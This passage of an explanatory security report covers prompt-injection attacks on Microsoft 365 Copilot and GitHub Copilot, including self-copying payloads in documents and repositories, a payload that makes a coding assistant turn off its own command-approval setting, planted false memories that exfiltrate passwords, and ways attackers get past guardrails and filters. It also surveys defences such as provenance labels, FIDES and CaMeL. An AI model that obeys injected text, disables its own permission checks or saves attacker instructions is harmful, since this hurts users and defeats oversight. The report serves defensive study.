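At the default threshold, the detector worked well on new payloads. It did worse on new emails, missing about one payload in 16 and flagging one harmless draft in eight. As the last column shows, catching every infected draft would mean flagging most ordinary email too, because a few infected drafts overlap very little with their sources. Users would soon ignore such a detector, so a firm would have to accept some misses or retrain the detector on the firm's own messages.

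The detector would be less reliable on reports than on emails, because Ben's second-quarter report may legitimately repeat whole paragraphs from the first, including definitions and legal notices, and so produce the same kind of overlap as a self-copying instruction. The detector would also miss a payload like Eve's, which changes an answer without copying itself. The researchers did not test it against attackers who knew how it worked, and such an attacker could try to make each copy look different from the last.

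They also considered letting the assistant store email only from known senders. This would keep the stranger's message out of Ben's database. But if the payload got in some other way, the next email carrying it would come from Ben, and Carla's assistant would store it because he is on her list of known senders.

### Payloads in code repositories

Programmers keep a project's code and its history in a repository, usually with a README, a file that explains what the project is and how to use it. Coding assistants read the README to learn about the project, as a new colleague would. After a company copies an outside project into its own systems, the README serves as internal documentation, even though nobody at the company wrote it.

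In June 2025, Johann Rehberger and Markus Vervier separately told Microsoft about a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant distinct from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Rehberger describes the flaw in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, and Vervier's company, Persistent Security, describes it in *Part III*. GitHub Copilot could edit project files without asking the developer, including the code editor's settings file, which controlled whether the assistant needed permission to run commands. A payload in a README or code file could therefore make the assistant turn off this requirement and then run the attacker's commands on the developer's computer.

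Both researchers showed this by opening the calculator, a common, harmless way to prove that an attacker could run any program. Rehberger went further and got the assistant to download malware and connect the computer to a server from which an attacker could control it. In Persistent Security's version, the developer had only asked the assistant to review the code. The company reports that the attack worked with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini, among others. Rehberger also tried a payload written in invisible characters. It worked several times, but he found the method unreliable, and models often refused to follow the instructions.

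Persistent Security calls the flaw "wormable", meaning that a worm could use it to spread. Its post describes the assistant copying the payload into other files and projects as it edits them, as Morris II does with emails. The company published a video in which a payload moved into a project from a second project included inside it. That is one hop, and the post gives no measurements of longer chains. Embrace The Red describes another route, in which the attacker's commands install ordinary malware, which then inserts the payload into the developer's other projects and uploads the changes. This could be more reliable because malware doesn't depend on a model copying text, but Rehberger says only that the spread to other projects is possible and did not demonstrate it.

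By contrast, the Toronto worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) uses its own language model to work out how to break into each computer it reaches.

Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025 and credits both Rehberger and Vervier with reporting it. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022, one of Microsoft's code editors, as the first safe release in its series. Unlike the fix for EchoLeak, this one requires customers to act, according to Microsoft's advisory. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) gives the severity as 7.8 out of 10 and reproduces Microsoft's assessment that nobody had exploited the flaw and that exploitation was less likely. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the official record, includes a rating from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that an attacker could not automate the attack.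 This rating makes sense for an attack that depends on a developer asking the assistant for help, though it is hard to reconcile with the term "wormable".

The first fix may have been incomplete. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a page that collects public comments on the flaw, includes a November 2025 post by someone who claims to have bypassed the fix and says that Microsoft had since released another fix, CVE-2025-64660. Still, software can stop an assistant from changing its own permissions, however persuasive the payload is. A rule against copying is harder to write, because editing a README or adding a comment to code is part of a coding assistant's job. Rehberger would prefer the assistant to get a person's approval before it changes any file. Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, similarly told developers in August 2025 that they still had to watch what the models did. According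 to The Stack, he found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant to his test attacks but could still trick it reliably.

### When a payload spreads and when it dies out

A simple model shows what determines whether a payload spreads. Suppose people use each carrier in n later drafts. The assistant obeys and copies the payload with probability p, and the copy survives the user's editing with probability q. Each carrier then produces an average of R new ones, where

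R = n × p × q.

With the made-up values n = 6, p = 0.4 and q = 0.7, R is 1.68. One original carrier leads to 1.68 carriers in the first generation of copies, 2.8 in the second and about 13 in the fifth. If a better model halves p to 0.2, R falls to 0.84 and each generation is smaller than the one before. The total across all generations, including the original carrier, is then 1 ÷ (1 − 0.84), or about 6 carriers.

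The threshold is R = 1, where each carrier produces one new carrier on average. The number of carriers grows above this threshold until there are no new drafts left to infect or somebody intervenes. If R is below 1, the payload eventually disappears, though another hostile document can start a new chain.

This makes imperfect defences more useful than they seem in Måløy's test, where one working payload was enough to show that Copilot was still vulnerable. A defence that stops half of the copying can't guarantee that Ben's report is safe, but it ends the spread in this example. Using each report in three later drafts instead of six would also end it, as would better editing that lowered q from 0.7 to 0.35.

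R is an average, so a chain can still die out by chance, especially at the start. If R is 1.68 and each draft is independent of the others, there is a 14 percent chance that none of the first six drafts becomes a carrier, and about a 24 percent chance that the chain eventually dies out by itself.

The model also doesn't include how long each generation takes. Five generations of quarterly reports would take 15 months, which gives a firm time to notice. At the speed Cohen reports for email, five generations might take 5 to 15 days.

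### Why a few templates can matter more than the average

A payload can be dangerous even when the average p is low. If four payloads in five never work on a firm's assistant and the fifth always does, the average p is 0.2, which gives a reassuring R of 0.84. But the payload that works has a p of 1 and an R of 4.2, and because it copies itself word for word, all its descendants have the same p and R. A firm that tests its assistant should look at the most successful payload as well as the average.

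Some documents are also reused much more than others. In a hypothetical folder of 100 documents, people use 98 of them in one later draft each and the other two, both templates, in 101 drafts each. The average is three drafts per document, though no document is close to it. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.7, R is again 0.84. A payload in an ordinary file fails to produce a copy 72 percent of the time. But if somebody updates a template with the assistant while a carrier is among the sources, the template can produce about 28 new carriers.

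The expected total of about six carriers therefore poorly describes what any one firm would see, because most hostile documents would lead to one or two carriers and a few would lead to dozens. A firm that had seen several harmless cases might conclude that the payload doesn't spread, when it just hadn't reached a template yet. Code repositories have a similar pattern, since thousands of projects may include the same popular repository.

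The same unevenness makes prevention easier, because the firm in this example would have to guard only 2 of its 100 files. If it kept the assistant from editing the two templates and had a person check every change to them, the remaining documents would have an R of only 0.28.

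## Instructions saved in an assistant's memory

Copilot keeps notes about Ben that can enter every conversation he has with it. Vendors call these notes the assistant's memory. The assistant writes them in one session, and the software places them in the context window of later ones. If a note contains an injected instruction, that instruction can return without anyone attaching or searching for a file.

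In *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI*, Dobson (2026) describes memory as selected summaries of earlier conversations that the software adds to the current prompt without changing the model. Deleting a summary therefore ends its direct influence. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) explain that memory appeals to developers because it lets an assistant recall the details that matter for a task without a very large context window.

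Copilot's memory can hold Ben's preferences, details of past projects and rules he has set, such as always writing formally. He doesn't have to enter all of this himself. Copilot can also pick out highlights from a user's emails, chats and meetings, and it does this by default, according to itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* (2025), a repost of a Microsoft notice. Microsoft is now extending memory to users' chat history and expects to finish the rollout in late October 2026.

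### Why a saved note resembles the user's own wish

Suppose Ben asks Copilot to summarise a steel supplier's web page in April. Hidden text on the page causes Copilot to save a note that Ben prefers this supplier's price forecasts. In July he starts a new chat and asks where steel prices are heading. The web page is no longer in the context window, but the note remains. Like the report that Ben drafted from the market analysis, the note has an internal author (Copilot) and an internal location (Ben's saved memory), and neither shows that the note came from the website.

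The note may be more dangerous than the report, because memory exists partly to hold instructions. Copilot is supposed to follow a note about Ben's preferred style, so a general rule against obeying saved notes would defeat the purpose of the feature. Microsoft warns in a post on the subject that an assistant treats injected notes as legitimate user preferences. Hidden text on a web page should have no authority, but it can gain some of Ben's authority when it is saved as a note.

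Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Giorgio Severi, a Microsoft researcher, defines it on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2026) as deliberately corrupting an AI agent's persistent state.

### Rehberger's false memories

Johann Rehberger, who also found the flaw in GitHub Copilot, noticed in 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot had gained a tool for recording memories. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, his write-up on Embrace The Red of a talk in Singapore, describes how an outsider could use the tool. In one demonstration, a payload in a document made Copilot save false facts about the user, including that he was 102 years old and preferred answers in Mandarin. Copilot then answered his English questions in Mandarin, even in new conversations. The words "Memory updated" appeared in small type under the user's message when the facts were saved. A payload could also delete genuine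 memories, which would help an attacker hide the attack.

In a more harmful version, the user uploaded what looked like a biography of Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Copilot produced a normal one that ended by asking whether the information had been helpful. Whether the user answered yes or no, Copilot then saved the attacker's note. Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation, because the payload triggers a tool only after a later message. He found that the delay often got an attack past Copilot's guardrails, presumably because the action then seemed to follow from something the user had typed.

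Whenever the user pasted a password or code into a later conversation, the saved note made Copilot create a small web page and open a preview of it. Loading the preview sent the secret to the attacker's server. Until somebody deleted it, Rehberger's note worked in every later conversation without needing the Einstein document again, whereas in EchoLeak, Copilot had to retrieve the hostile email each time.

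Rehberger reported the leak through the preview on 16 October 2025 and the complete attack on 19 November. Microsoft told him in December that it had fixed the memory flaws, and it finished closing the preview route on 5 March 2026. He suspects that the memory fix consisted of further model training and filters on incoming text, so it may not stop every wording of the attack. Closing the preview route does not stop a note that only changes Copilot's answers. Neither fix would by itself remove a note that Copilot had already saved, so firms that had memory switched on in 2025 have reason to check their old entries.

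The public record of the flaw, CVE-2026-24299, covers only part of this. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's rating of 5.3 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. With integrity rated that way, a false memory that leaked nothing would score zero under the standard formula. Rehberger judges that the attack affected both the integrity and the confidentiality of every future conversation. The record lists no known exploitation.

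### A web page that followed the user to work

In June 2026 Håkon Måløy disclosed that a hostile web page could add a memory to Copilot when a user asked Copilot to summarise the page. According to iTnews, the memory stayed active in both web and work sessions until the user deleted it manually.

A firm that tries to keep outside material away from its own files could exclude suppliers' sites from the index and stop Copilot from using outside emails. But the web page in Måløy's test didn't have to be in either the index or a mailbox. If Ben summarised the page once while browsing, the note would be in Copilot's memory when he next asked about company business.

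iTnews counts this among the flaws Måløy found in 2026. If that is right, Microsoft's fix of December 2025 had left at least one way to write to memory open. Microsoft has since fixed this one too, and in his July post on En Klype Salt Måløy treats it as no longer exploitable.

The security company Varonis found a similar weakness in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch*, when Copilot summarised a web page containing an attacker's instructions, it saved them in the user's permanent memory. Varonis reported this and two related flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released fixes on 18 August 2026, according to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*. The alert mentions no evidence of real attacks. Copilot Personal is a separate product, so the date of the fixes doesn't mean that Microsoft 365 Copilot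 was vulnerable to the same page until August. But Rehberger, Måløy and Varonis all got an assistant to save a stranger's text during an ordinary task such as summarising.

### Companies that asked to be remembered

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that businesses were already trying to plant memories in AI assistants as a form of marketing. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses in email traffic and found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. The prompts were meant to make an assistant remember the company, typically as a trusted source or one to cite in future. The most aggressive prompts also added a full advertisement for the product. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

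The researchers came across the practice while looking into prompt injection, according to Microsoft's introduction to a podcast about the work. The prompts were in links, often behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI" on a company's website. Clicking the button opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request includes the summary the reader expects, but also an instruction to remember the company.

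Links are a convenient way to plant instructions in an assistant's memory. Most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address, and free software lets website owners easily add a button with such a link. One package is advertised as a way to help sites build a presence in AI memory. But the researchers collected links, so their sample would not have included payloads in the body of a Word file or in white text on a web page, however common those were. The findings therefore don't show that companies use links more often than hidden text.

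A prompt in a link also avoids some of the defences against indirect prompt injection, such as spotlighting, because the company's text appears where Ben's own request would go. Copilot processes it as if Ben had typed it.

Microsoft gives no success rate. Its figure of 50 counts different wordings, each of which may have reached a few people or many. It doesn't count the people who clicked, the assistants that saved a note, or the later recommendations that changed. Microsoft says the effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. The researchers may also have missed some attempts. The searches they recommend to security teams look for words such as "remember" and "cite", and if they used similar searches themselves, they would have overlooked prompts that made the same request in other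 words.

A marketing department's successful note could unintentionally make someone else's injected instructions more likely to work. Many of the websites host comments or forums, and Microsoft points out that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust whatever strangers post there.

### What Microsoft does about false memories

Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), posted on 22 June, credits Rehberger as the first to find the problem, along with Måløy and a third researcher, Gal Zror. It describes two checks made before Copilot saves a note. In the first, classifiers look for injected instructions and remove them. The second, Task Adherence, compares what Copilot is about to do with what the user wanted.

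Task Adherence is well suited to catching the Einstein attack. The user had asked for a summary and then answered a question about whether it was helpful, and neither message gave a reason to save a rule about passwords. It is less suited to catching the "Summarize with AI" links, because the request to remember the company is part of the user's message, so the user appears to want the note saved. Microsoft says the check runs on every "explicit" memory write, but when Copilot draws highlights from Ben's emails in the background, there may be no request to compare them with.

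The post also says that Copilot records memory updates in the organisation's audit logs, where security staff can search for them. This seems to be a recent improvement, since Rehberger quotes Microsoft documentation from April saying that memory actions left no entries in Purview, the company's compliance tool. A log entry shows when a memory changed, which helps an investigator find the session to examine. Microsoft says it aims to trace a memory from its source to the answers it influenced, but it doesn't claim to have achieved this.

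Other measures apply after Copilot has saved a note. Administrators can control personalisation for the whole tenant, and they can search for and remove AI-related data with the tools they already use for legal requests. Microsoft also wants systems to recheck a memory before using it, in case it is out of date or somebody has tampered with it. Users can view their saved memories in Copilot's settings and delete any they don't recognise. The notes are short and visible, so checking them is much easier than searching a Word document for white text. Ben would notice a note that he is 102 years old, but he might not question one that he trusts a particular market analyst, especially if he had read the analyst's work.

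Rehberger proposes that the assistant ask the user before saving a memory, unless the user's original message clearly asked for one. Frequent requests would annoy people, and many would click yes without reading. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a more selective approach proposed by the security company Forcepoint. The software gives each new memory a risk score and holds it for confirmation if it contradicts an existing one. Anything about payments, bank details or security contacts gets extra weight. If Ben's assistant had already saved the name of the firm's travel agent, for example, a web page couldn't replace it with another without confirmation.

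Part of the score depends on phrases meant to shape future behaviour, such as "from now on". An attacker can reword those, and Ben might use them himself when setting a real preference. The checks on contradictions and bank details look more useful, because an attacker who wants to redirect a payment has to mention an account somewhere.

### From one session to the next, and from Ben to Carla

A false memory carries a payload from Ben's session in April to his session in July, but doesn't by itself spread it to Carla's Copilot. The memory that Copilot builds from emails, chats and meetings is private to each user, according to itelio, and Copilot stores it in the user's mailbox.

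Carla is affected only if something leaves Ben's account. If the note makes Copilot favour one supplier's forecasts, she might get a slanted report. If the note also contains an instruction to copy a payload into his documents, as in the Word test, each report he shares could carry that payload. Nobody appears to have published a test that combines the two, but the instruction Rehberger planted was long and specific, so a memory can evidently hold more than a simple preference.

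The combination would increase spread by raising n, the number of later drafts in which people use a carrier, in the formula R = n × p × q. Suppose people use an infected report in three later drafts. Ben writes ten drafts a month with Copilot, so if nobody finds the note in his memory for six months, it could affect 60. With the earlier made-up values of p = 0.4 and q = 0.7, the report would produce 0.84 new carriers on average and the note about 17. A general note might well work less often than a payload in a source document, but even if p were 0.05, the note would produce about two.

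A private memory can also undo a clean-up. Suppose the firm finds the payload and deletes every infected file. The SharePoint index in ConfusedPilot dropped deleted text within minutes, but a note in Ben's memory stays until somebody removes it, and it could infect his next report. Searching the finance folder wouldn't reveal the cause.

When a team shares an assistant's memory, the payload can reach Carla without a document. Suppose the finance team's assistant keeps common notes for its 12 members. Ben summarises the supplier's page, the assistant saves the false note, and the next person to ask about steel prices gets an answer based on it. If Carla, who never saw the page, looks at the notes, she may assume that a colleague added this one deliberately. Cleaning up is easier than with private memories because one deletion protects all 12 people, but somebody has to realise that the note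 is false.

A team can end up with an assistant memory even if its software has no feature called "memory". If an assistant keeps a page of project notes in a SharePoint folder and reads it before each task, the page serves as a memory.

### A test in which one user's questions changed the memory

The best-known experiment on this kind of attack is MINJA, short for Memory Injection Attack, which researchers presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. According to TechRadar, the attacker had no access to the memory store and could only send the agent questions, as any user could. The first questions included hints that led the agent towards a false conclusion. The attacker then gradually shortened the hints until the suspicious wording was gone, but the agent still saved a false record of its work.

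In tests with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, the attack planted a record more than 95 percent of the time and produced the result the attacker wanted more than 70 percent of the time. An attacker who can only ask the agent questions can affect another person only if the agent uses the same memory for both of them, so these rates are most relevant to shared memory. They suggest that letting colleagues use such an assistant can also let each of them change its answers for everyone else.

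The rates are probably too high for a real office. According to a January 2026 paper on agents that handle health records, cited by TechRadar, the MINJA researchers worked under idealised conditions, and little is known about how such attacks fare in realistic ones. The models they tested are also small and old by now. Chang and colleagues found that planted documents were harder to retrieve when they competed with genuine ones on the same subjects. A busy team's memory would contain many such genuine records, which might protect it in the same way.

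MINJA also tested a different situation from Ben's. Its attacker used the agent himself and could adjust his questions as he went, so he resembles Eve, the insider in ConfusedPilot, more than the owner of a hostile website. In a closer test, one employee would summarise a hostile page, and researchers would count how many colleagues got a changed answer over the following weeks. Until somebody runs one, a firm could let every colleague's assistant read a shared memory but have a person approve each new entry, as with a heavily used template.

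## Carrying a source's origin into the files made from it

Most of the attacks described so far end with outside text in something that looks internal. A market analysis becomes part of Ben's report, a supplier's email becomes a note in the finance folder, and a web page becomes an entry in Copilot's memory. Software could counter this by labeling whatever Copilot makes from a source with that source's origin.

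Kenneth Biba, a computer scientist at the MITRE Corporation, described such a rule in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He gave every program and file an integrity level. When a program read a lower-level file, it dropped to that file's level and could then change only files at or below that level. Biba called this a low-water mark because the program's level shows the lowest point it has reached.

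For documents, the rule says that the integrity of an output is the lowest integrity among its inputs:

integrity of the draft = min(integrity of source 1, …, integrity of source n).

Suppose Ben's firm uses level 3 for approved accounts and policies, level 2 for employees' working files and level 1 for anything from outside. Ben's report draws on the accounts, Carla's sales notes and the outside market analysis, so it gets level 1 even though his name is on it. Carla's second-quarter report draws on Ben's, so it gets level 1 too. Like Outlook's external-sender mark, the label doesn't depend on the payload's wording, but it also passes from each file to the files made from it, however many times that happens.

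The rule depends on the first label being right. In ConfusedPilot, Eve wrote her false sales report as an employee, so it would get level 2. Alice's genuine report would rank higher only if the firm had formally approved it.

### Labels that Copilot already copies

Copilot already follows a similar rule for confidentiality. Organisations can use Microsoft Purview, a data protection product, to define sensitivity labels such as Confidential and Highly Confidential. When Copilot drafts from labelled files in Word, PowerPoint or Outlook, the draft inherits the label with the highest priority, according to Microsoft training material. A proposal that draws on a Confidential brief and a Highly Confidential analysis is therefore labelled Highly Confidential. If Copilot can't apply the inherited label, it doesn't add the content. Collab365's *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels*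 (2026) reports that Microsoft's release notes of 1 July describe the same rule for files that Copilot generates.

Much of the software needed for a low-water mark therefore exists, but it tracks secrecy, where text that mixes secret and public sources should count as secret. A low-water mark tracks reliability, so text with any unreliable source should count as unreliable. Microsoft describes label inheritance only for secrecy and mentions no integrity label that Copilot passes on.

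An administrator might try to fill the gap with a sensitivity label called "Contains outside text". Somebody would have to apply it to the market analysis before Copilot read the file, because Copilot creates no labels of its own. According to Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*, a draft made from unlabelled sources has no label unless the app or a company policy adds one.

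A harder problem is that Copilot passes on only the label with the higher priority. If Ben combines a Highly Confidential salary file with the market analysis, the draft should be marked as both secret and partly from outside, but it inherits only one of those labels. Labels that combine secrecy and origin don't solve this. A draft made from a "Confidential, internal" source and a "Public, external" one should be "Confidential, external", but neither source has that label to pass on. Origin therefore needs a separate label with its own inheritance rule.

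A stricter option, which firms already have, is to keep outside documents away from Copilot. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) describes a label setting, available since mid-2024, that marks individual documents Copilot should not process. Labelling the market analysis this way would have kept it out of Ben's report, but it would also have prevented Ben from using Copilot on the analysis at all.

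### How FIDES separates decisions from untrusted text

Microsoft researchers have built a form of the low-water mark into an AI agent called FIDES, which labels all data as trusted or untrusted and tracks who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Microsoft listed FIDES as research in its July 2025 post on defences, so the results below don't describe Copilot.

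Suppose Ben asks the agent to summarise his three latest emails and send the summary to Carla. A language model called the planner decides what to do at each step. In an ordinary agent, the emails enter the planner's context window. Under the low-water rule, everything the planner does afterwards counts as untrusted, so the software has to block the planner from sending the summary.

FIDES avoids this by putting the text of each email in a variable, a named container, and giving the planner only the name. The planner passes the names to a second language model, which has no tools and can only return text. This isolated model reads the emails and writes the summary, which FIDES puts in another variable marked untrusted. The planner then requests to send that variable's contents to Carla without having read them.

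Ordinary program code checks the labels before any action with consequences. It can require that the planner chose the action without reading untrusted text, or that the recipients have permission to read the data. A payload in one of the emails can distort the summary, but it can't add a recipient or start a bank transfer. The design also has separate inputs to which a programmer can attach separate authority, which Copilot lacked in the earlier comparison with Hardy's compiler.

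Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what an email says. For example, Ben might ask the agent to schedule a meeting if anyone has requested one. The isolated model can answer that question with a yes or no. An attacker may be able to force a false "yes", but a yes-or-no answer can't carry a new instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES when its label checks were off. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks. The protection had a cost even when nobody was attacking:

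| Percentage of tasks completed, no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding the untrusted text recovered some of the performance lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where the rules allowed many tools to run after the planner had read untrusted text. Some of the failures came from GPT-4o confusing the names of variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. But many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rule is meant to prevent, so a better model wouldn't complete those tasks.

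### CaMeL and the plan made in advance

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also keeps untrusted text away from the planner. Its planner writes a program from the user's request. For Ben's summary, the program would fetch three emails, pass them to an isolated model and send the result to Carla. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what AI agents do, describes this as isolating control flow from data flow. The emails can affect the contents of the summary but not the steps in the program.

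*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on anything the tools return. The FIDES planner can open a variable and read it, but doing so makes its context window untrusted and restricts its later actions. FIDES is therefore more flexible when the next step depends on a document's contents.

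Kolluri and colleagues, citing the papers on both systems, put the loss in completed tasks at up to 30 percent on AgentDojo. But they consider the usual comparison unfair because the unprotected agent in such tests acts without asking anyone, whereas many commercial agents ask a person to approve risky actions. Labels show which actions are safe without approval. In the researchers' tests, even a basic label system cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

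Some early evidence also suggests that limits on actions hold up against attackers who study them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defence of this kind with attacks adapted to it. The attacks succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent before the adaptation. The results are preliminary, the sample was only three, and the test didn't include CaMeL.

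### When the outside words belong in the draft

Neither design fully covers the task in the Word test. Ben wants the market analysis to shape his report, so the isolated model has to read it together with the accounts. The payload can then make that model halve the revenue figure and copy the payload into the draft. The planner saves the draft without reading it. Every step matches what Ben asked for, so there is no forbidden action for the checks to block.

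Costa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their example, the isolated model might follow an instruction in an email to leave the summary empty. They suggest a stricter policy under which the text itself must also come from trusted sources. For Ben, this policy would rule out any report that used the market analysis.

The count of zero successful attacks is also limited evidence that FIDES would protect drafting. AgentDojo recorded three successes against FIDES with its checks on, and the researchers discounted all three after inspecting them. Across all the systems they tested, one reason for discounting an attack was that it changed only text, without altering the agent's actions or leaking secrets. An attack that halved a revenue figure in a draft would fit that description. FIDES also treats the model's replies to the user as harmless, and in Word those replies would include the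 draft itself.

Labels would still help when Carla's assistant encounters Ben's report. In FIDES's formal model, a file that the agent writes takes on the labels of everything that went into it, so Ben's report would stay untrusted and Carla's planner wouldn't read it directly. The payload could still travel from report to report through the isolated models, but each copy would keep its untrusted label and couldn't make Carla's assistant send an email. AgentDojo tests separate tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the labels would survive when people save, move and reopen files.

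A firm could protect the figures by dividing up the drafting. One isolated model would write the financial section from the accounts alone, another would write the market section from the analysis, and ordinary code would join the sections. The payload could distort the market section but couldn't reach the model that writes the revenue figure. A person would have to write any comparison between the two sections, such as "we grew faster than the market". This use of the design is an extrapolation that Costa and colleagues didn't test.

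### How quickly a low mark spreads

The main objection to the low-water mark is that it soon labels almost everything untrusted, a problem security researchers call label creep. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that cautious labelling can make agents unusable unless there are safe rules for relaxing the labels.

Suppose 5 percent of a firm's files are marked low-integrity, and a draft gets the same mark if any of its sources has it. If each draft uses 10 independently chosen sources, about 40 percent of drafts get the mark (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If a second generation of drafts uses only the first drafts, marked and unmarked, as sources, more than 99 percent get it (1 − 0.60¹⁰).

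Most drafts would mix old and new files. With five original files and five first-generation drafts as sources, 94 percent of the new drafts would still get the mark. Using fewer sources lowers that share much more. With three sources per draft, 14 percent of the first generation would get the mark, as would 37 percent of a second generation made only from the first.

The low mark may spread more slowly in practice because real sources aren't independent. Payroll reports mostly draw on payroll files, so outside text might be common in the purchasing department and rare in payroll. But in a department that works with suppliers every day, nearly every report could have the low mark within a few quarters. Employees there would learn to ignore it, and a rule that kept Copilot from using marked files would leave it with few files to use.

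### Ways to keep the labels useful

A person can check a document and raise its label, which Kolluri and colleagues call endorsement. In their example, an email lists ten tasks, and the user checks the email once instead of approving each action separately. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent that takes its own labels into account when planning and can ask for endorsement. It needed human intervention up to 1.9 times less often than FIDES.

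Endorsement also slows label creep. If employees checked and cleared 90 percent of the marked drafts in the first generation, only about 4 percent of all drafts in that generation would keep the mark, and the share in the second generation would be about 34 percent instead of more than 99. But someone would have to check 36 of every 100 first-generation drafts properly. If Ben read the market analysis in Word before endorsing it, he would miss the white paragraph and give the payload a trusted label, which would be worse than having no label system.

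Firms may want to automate the checking. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could raise a document's label after a filter finds no payload in it, but they warn that relying on filters can weaken the guarantee. If the filter missed a payload, the document would get a higher label than it should.

Another option is to label passages instead of whole files. FIDES can label individual fields, such as the subject and body of an email. In Ben's report, the market section could have a low mark while the financial section kept a high one. This is safe only if different models wrote the sections from different sources. If one model read everything, the payload could have influenced any sentence. In the Word test, it changed the financial figures, not the description of the market.

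Software can also check which sources a draft needed. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that looks for a smaller set of passages that would produce a similar answer, then regenerates the answer from that set alone. If the market analysis added nothing to the report, the new draft wouldn't use it or inherit its label. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a paper on preventing privacy leaks, also tries to limit label creep by passing on labels only from sources that influenced the output. Under either approach, a report that does use the analysis would still inherit its label.

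A firm could also let Copilot read marked files freely but restrict what it does with them. Ben could still use Copilot to summarise and compare suppliers' offers, but it would need a person's approval to change a payment, save a memory or edit a template based on anything in them. Copilot would then remain useful for reading even if most files had a low mark. The restriction would be most valuable for heavily reused templates, but it wouldn't stop a false figure from entering an ordinary report.

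### A record of sources and edits

Måløy has proposed a record of sources that would also list the edits a model made. A low mark on Ben's report would show only that some of it came from outside, while this record would identify the market analysis as the source.

This would make cleanup much easier. If the firm learned in September that the website had been compromised in April, it could search for every file that listed the analysis as a source, then for every file that used one of those. The first search would find Ben's report and the second would find Carla's. The record of edits could show that Copilot had changed €40 million to €20 million and added a paragraph at the end. The firm could also lower the labels of all these files at once, even if somebody had since endorsed them.

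The record should cover everything in the context window, not just the sources that Copilot cites. Eve's report and the EchoLeak email each influenced an answer that did not cite it. Ordinary software should write the record, since a payload could make a model leave something out. The record would still have gaps when somebody copied a paragraph into an email or retyped a number.

A record of a file's origin doesn't stop an attack by itself, because Copilot could still follow injected instructions in a file whose history was complete and accurate. FIDES offers a label that lists everyone who could have contributed to a text. If a draft uses one source that Ben and Carla could have written and another that Carla and a supplier could have written, its label names all three. Both an automatic check and a later investigation could use this list, though after several generations of files it might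 include much of the company.

### Filters that look for payloads

Filters avoid label creep because they are meant to catch payloads and let harmless outside text through. But an attacker can reword a payload until it passes, as the fixes in Word showed.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, including four filters. The automated attacks, which had access to each filter's confidence score, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 percent of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful payloads didn't look harmful, and a filter that caught them would also have flagged more legitimate text. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

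Most real attackers can't see a confidence score, but Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people got hundreds of payloads past the filters. Microsoft's filter, Prompt Shields, wasn't among the four. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and stopping those attackers could be enough to bring the average spread below one new carrier per file.

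False alarms are another difficulty, and their rate depends heavily on the kind of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured how often filters flagged harmless results from an agent's tools. One Protect AI filter flagged 0.5 percent of ordinary web pages and 1.2 percent of emails, but 30.1 percent of the tool results in AgentDojo, where it would have stopped 69.1 percent of the tasks. Across the filters studied, the rate ranged from zero to more than 90 percent. A firm can't assume that a filter with few false alarms on email will also have few when Copilot looks up a calendar entry.

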